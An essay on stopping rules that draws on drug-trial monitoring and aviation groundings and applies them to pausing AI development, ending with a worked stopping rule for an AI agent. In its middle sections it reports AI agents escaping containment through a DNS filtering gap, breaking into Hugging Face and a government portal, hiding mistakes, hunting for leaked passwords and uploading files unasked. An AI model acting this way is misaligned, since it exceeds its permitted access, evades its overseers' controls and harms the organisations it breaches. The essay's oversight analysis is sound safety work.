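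### Why the boundaries come first

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A trial of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the committee tests the data once. If the committee tests after each fifth of the data arrives, and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Five separate trials, each tested once, would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false alarm. The figure for one trial is lower because each test includes all the earlier data.

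A committee that uses earlier results to choose when to look again has a worse problem, because nobody can say how many looks it would have taken if those results had been different. Statisticians avoid this by fixing the boundaries for stopping beforehand. John Haybittle in 1971, and Richard Peto and colleagues in 1976, suggested requiring a very low p-value at every early look, typically below 0.001, and keeping the usual 0.05 for the final analysis. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing.) With four early looks, the total chance of a false alarm can't exceed 4 × 0.001 + 0.05, or 5.4%.

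Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts even higher and falls as data accumulate. It uses the z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. At look k of five, the trial stops if the z-score exceeds

2.04 × √(5/k)

which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Share of data | Haybittle–Peto: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
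|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Both boundaries make it hard to stop early because early results swing widely. In a British leukaemia trial that Keith Wheatley and David Clayton described in 2003, an early analysis suggested that a fifth course of chemotherapy roughly halved deaths. The committee let the trial continue, and the difference disappeared.

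### A lower bar for harm

A committee usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Doctors need convincing evidence that a treatment works before they change their practice, and stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate the benefit. The evidence of harm does not have to be as strong, because patients have no reason to take a treatment that doesn't work, even if it is harmless. Collecting more evidence would also injure more participants.

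The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women past the menopause, required less evidence to declare harm than to declare a benefit. Its rules allowed a 5% chance of wrongly declaring harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit, with further adjustments for testing several outcomes. In 2000 and 2001, its monitoring board had participants told that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots were more common among women on the hormones, but let the trial continue because the overall balance was unclear. In 2002 breast cancer rates crossed the boundary for harm, and the trial stopped after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. Women on the hormones had about eight more cases of breast cancer per 10,000 a year, too few for any one doctor to notice.

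A low threshold for stopping will sometimes end a trial of a good treatment after a run of bad luck, so committees treat the boundaries as guidelines and look at the other outcomes too. Researchers should still look for harm when they expect none. In the late 1980s, doctors commonly gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can precede sudden death. In a trial, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

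### How rofecoxib stayed on sale

After approval there is usually no control group, and the FDA relies heavily on reports of adverse events. Companies must pass on serious and unexpected ones within 15 days, but doctors and patients can choose whether to report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

Such reports work best for rare and distinctive harms. A neurologist who sees the brain infection linked to natalizumab will ask what the patient has been taking. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, caused heart attacks, which are common in older people, so doctors were less likely to suspect the drug.

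An early warning came in 2000 from a trial of about 8,000 patients with arthritis, in which heart attacks were several times more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The published article also left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, on the grounds that they had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on the market.

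A placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 people tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Each year, there were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients on the drug, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib for a year would therefore expect 0.75 events instead of 0.39, too small a difference to notice. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004. By then more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

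If a chatbot slightly worsened depression or medical decisions, the harm would be at least as hard to detect, because depression and poor medical decisions are already common. A developer could look for this harm by keeping some randomly chosen users on the older version for longer and comparing the two groups.

Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order new studies and label changes after approval, and by requiring it to search insurance and medical records for harms instead of waiting for reports. The same law set out the FDA's power to restrict how drugs are distributed. For years, pharmacies could dispense the schizophrenia drug clozapine only if patients had regular blood tests, because the drug can destroy white blood cells. The FDA ended that programme in 2025 because it judged that the programme was no longer needed and made clozapine harder to get.

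Full withdrawal can be slow because the company can object and ask for a hearing. Only the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately, by declaring the drug an imminent hazard, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Most dangerous drugs leave the market because the manufacturer gives in and withdraws them.

### Groundings and confidential reports

Aviation regulators can order a repair on every aircraft of a type. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that others of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, and an aircraft that doesn't comply can't legally fly. The directive can require anything from an inspection at the next service to grounding the whole fleet.

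In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel. The agency approved inspection instructions on 24 January, and each aircraft could fly again once it had passed inspection. This restart condition is a good model because it was specific and an inspector could check it.

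The earlier MAX crashes show the danger of having no firm trigger for grounding aircraft. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. That December, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA had no rule for how many expected crashes would ground a fleet, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came in March 2019, and China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the US did.

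Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. Putting NASA in charge was sensible because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can take away their licences.

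### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

For some years, AI companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of developers' policies. These conditions mostly concern what a model can do, whereas a committee monitoring a clinical trial tracks injuries to participants.

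On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company slowed development, as its safety framework required, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This decision came closer to a stopping rule than any other the company made that summer, because OpenAI had published the threshold beforehand and acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it, much as a trial committee acts before harm is proven.

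Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader halt. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff restarted jobs one at a time as each met new security requirements, giving priority to safety research. The company also now expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

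The rule had an early test on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. An agent reaching the open internet should presumably trigger the highest class of alert. If this alert was in that class, staff missed their own deadline by about two hours.

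OpenAI then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring noticed. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Keeping them running was reasonable, since the gap was in the research environment.

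| | Astra slowdown, 7 August | Training pause, disclosed 18 August | Pause of 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger set in advance? | Yes, a published capability threshold | No published rule required this pause | Partly; an alert rule covered the single run, but the wider pause was a fresh decision |
| Who decided? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who saw the data? | OpenAI's own teams | OpenAI's own teams; METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in | OpenAI's own teams, which published an incident report |
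| What allowed a restart? | Adequate safeguards, as OpenAI judged them | New security controls, job by job | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break out |

The September restart conditions were the best of the three because they specified a defect and a test. OpenAI also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one, so the model that got out never resumed training. But a company statement set a vaguer standard, that work would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

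No outside committee had to agree that the conditions were met. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. To its credit, OpenAI paused even though doing so was expensive, but a monitoring committee exists for cases in which the company does not want to pause.

### The stop button and the reviews

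In November, OpenAI described *Control Room*, a system that would have helped in September. It tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output from a model, and blocks the request if someone has cancelled that permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it blocks requests by default. It covers all research jobs that use frontier models, while the public services have their own means of shutdown.

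If someone had used Control Room to order a stop as soon as they saw the September alert, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the escape. Detection and response account for nearly all of that time, so cutting the 35 seconds to zero would change little. Letting the monitor stop the job itself would save more time, and according to 凤凰网 it can now do this for some risks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets this within three stages, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. During research, the model stays in a sealed environment without internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and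 its source code. During external deployment, customers also use the model, and some of them will try to misuse it.

Both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. The company also rechecks warnings from internal use before a release, much as the FDA expects phase 2 results before phase 3.

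Containment also needs testing after a restart. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company's strongest models attacked its new defences. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. An inspection that found no problems on 1 October would therefore have been weak evidence that containment would still hold in November, especially if the models inside had improved.

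### Who must be told, and how soon

A regulator can't pause a product over an incident it hasn't heard about. The new AI laws set deadlines for reporting incidents that are similar to those for drug trials, but they define reportable events differently.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | Unexpected reactions that may be due to the drug | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening; 15 days if otherwise serious | FDA and the trial's investigators |
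| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred | The state |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
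| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour by its models | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | The public |

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer might never report an agent that breaks into a company's computers but hurts nobody. Aviation regulators would count such an event as a near miss and want it reported.

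In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The authorities learned of it only in September. TechSpot reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. In November, Information Age reported that Australia's prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

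California's rule would probably not have applied, since nobody was hurt. The EU's five-day deadline might have, if the breach was serious enough, but the report would have gone to European officials. None of the three sets of rules requires the victim to be told first. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI supports a duty to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential data. Such a duty seems clearly right, because victims often don't know they have been breached. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs, and that two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

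Another weakness of deadlines that run from discovery is that a company that rarely checks its logs can take months to find an incident and still report on time. The law would need to require monitoring as well, or count the deadline from the day a competent company would have noticed the incident.

OpenAI's voluntary scheme covers much milder events. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, and that employees who think the company is wrong to withhold one can appeal to senior leadership. The first batch included models that hid mistakes, searched for leaked passwords and uploaded files to public websites without asking. Two of the uploads dated from October and January, months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Like the United crew's escape in 1974, they were warnings that did little harm, and other developers might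 have learned from them if they had heard sooner. A neutral body that took confidential reports from employees of any company, as NASA does from pilots, would suit these cases better than an appeal to one's own bosses.

### A worked stopping rule for an AI agent

All the figures in this example are assumed. A company offers an AI agent that resets passwords, moves files and installs software for 200 business customers. It plans a first stage of 50,000 tasks.

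**The event.** The company counts unauthorised access, meaning any task in which the agent opens a system, account or file that the customer did not permit it to use, whether or not it does damage. A reviewer from outside the product team examines each alert, and any alert the reviewer has not cleared within 24 hours counts as an event.

The limit is one event per 10,000 tasks. The company pauses the agent as soon as the running total reaches the figure in the last column.

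| Tasks so far | Events expected at the limit | Pause when the total reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,001–20,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 20,001–30,000 | 3 | 7 |
| 30,001–40,000 | 4 | 9 |
| 40,001–50,000 | 5 | 10 |

If events are independent and the true rate is exactly at the limit, each boundary alone has a 2–3% chance of a false alarm, and together they have about a 6.5% chance. The company can check after every task without raising that figure, because the running total never falls and each boundary stays fixed for 10,000 tasks.

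If the true rate is three times the limit, the rule has about a 35% chance of pausing the agent within the first 10,000 tasks, and a 94% chance by the end. At ten times the limit, it has a 99% chance of pausing it within the first 10,000. A more lenient boundary would cause fewer needless pauses but let a dangerous agent run for longer. If events come in clusters, perhaps because one trick works on many customers, the rule would trigger more pauses than calculated here, but a cluster is a good reason to stop anyway.

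One confirmed case of the agent disabling its monitor, or entering the systems of an organisation that is not a customer, is serious enough to stop all use of the agent, regardless of the total number of incidents.

Software automatically blocks new tasks when total harm reaches the limit. Employees can stop the agent sooner but can't raise the limit. Three outside experts, appointed by a regulator and paid from a levy on developers, receive the full logs within 24 hours, and only they can approve a restart. Affected customers are told within 72 hours. Every customer also needs a manual way to finish urgent work, since halting an agent halfway through a hospital's software update could itself cause harm.

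Before the agent can restart, the company has to reproduce the failure, fix its cause and show that the old attack no longer works. The fixed agent must then complete 30,000 varied test tasks in a sealed environment without an event, which by the rule of three supports an event rate below 1 in 10,000, provided that the tests resemble real work. It returns to service at 1,000 tasks a day, and the count starts again from zero only because the fixed agent is a new version. A second pause for the same cause ends the deployment.

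Finishing all 50,000 tasks without a pause would not by itself justify wider release. An agent could finish with nine events, and its true rate could still be about three times the limit. The experts would need a separate rule for wider release, with a higher standard of proof. For example, they could require the upper end of the 95% range to be below the limit, which would allow no more than one event in 50,000 tasks.
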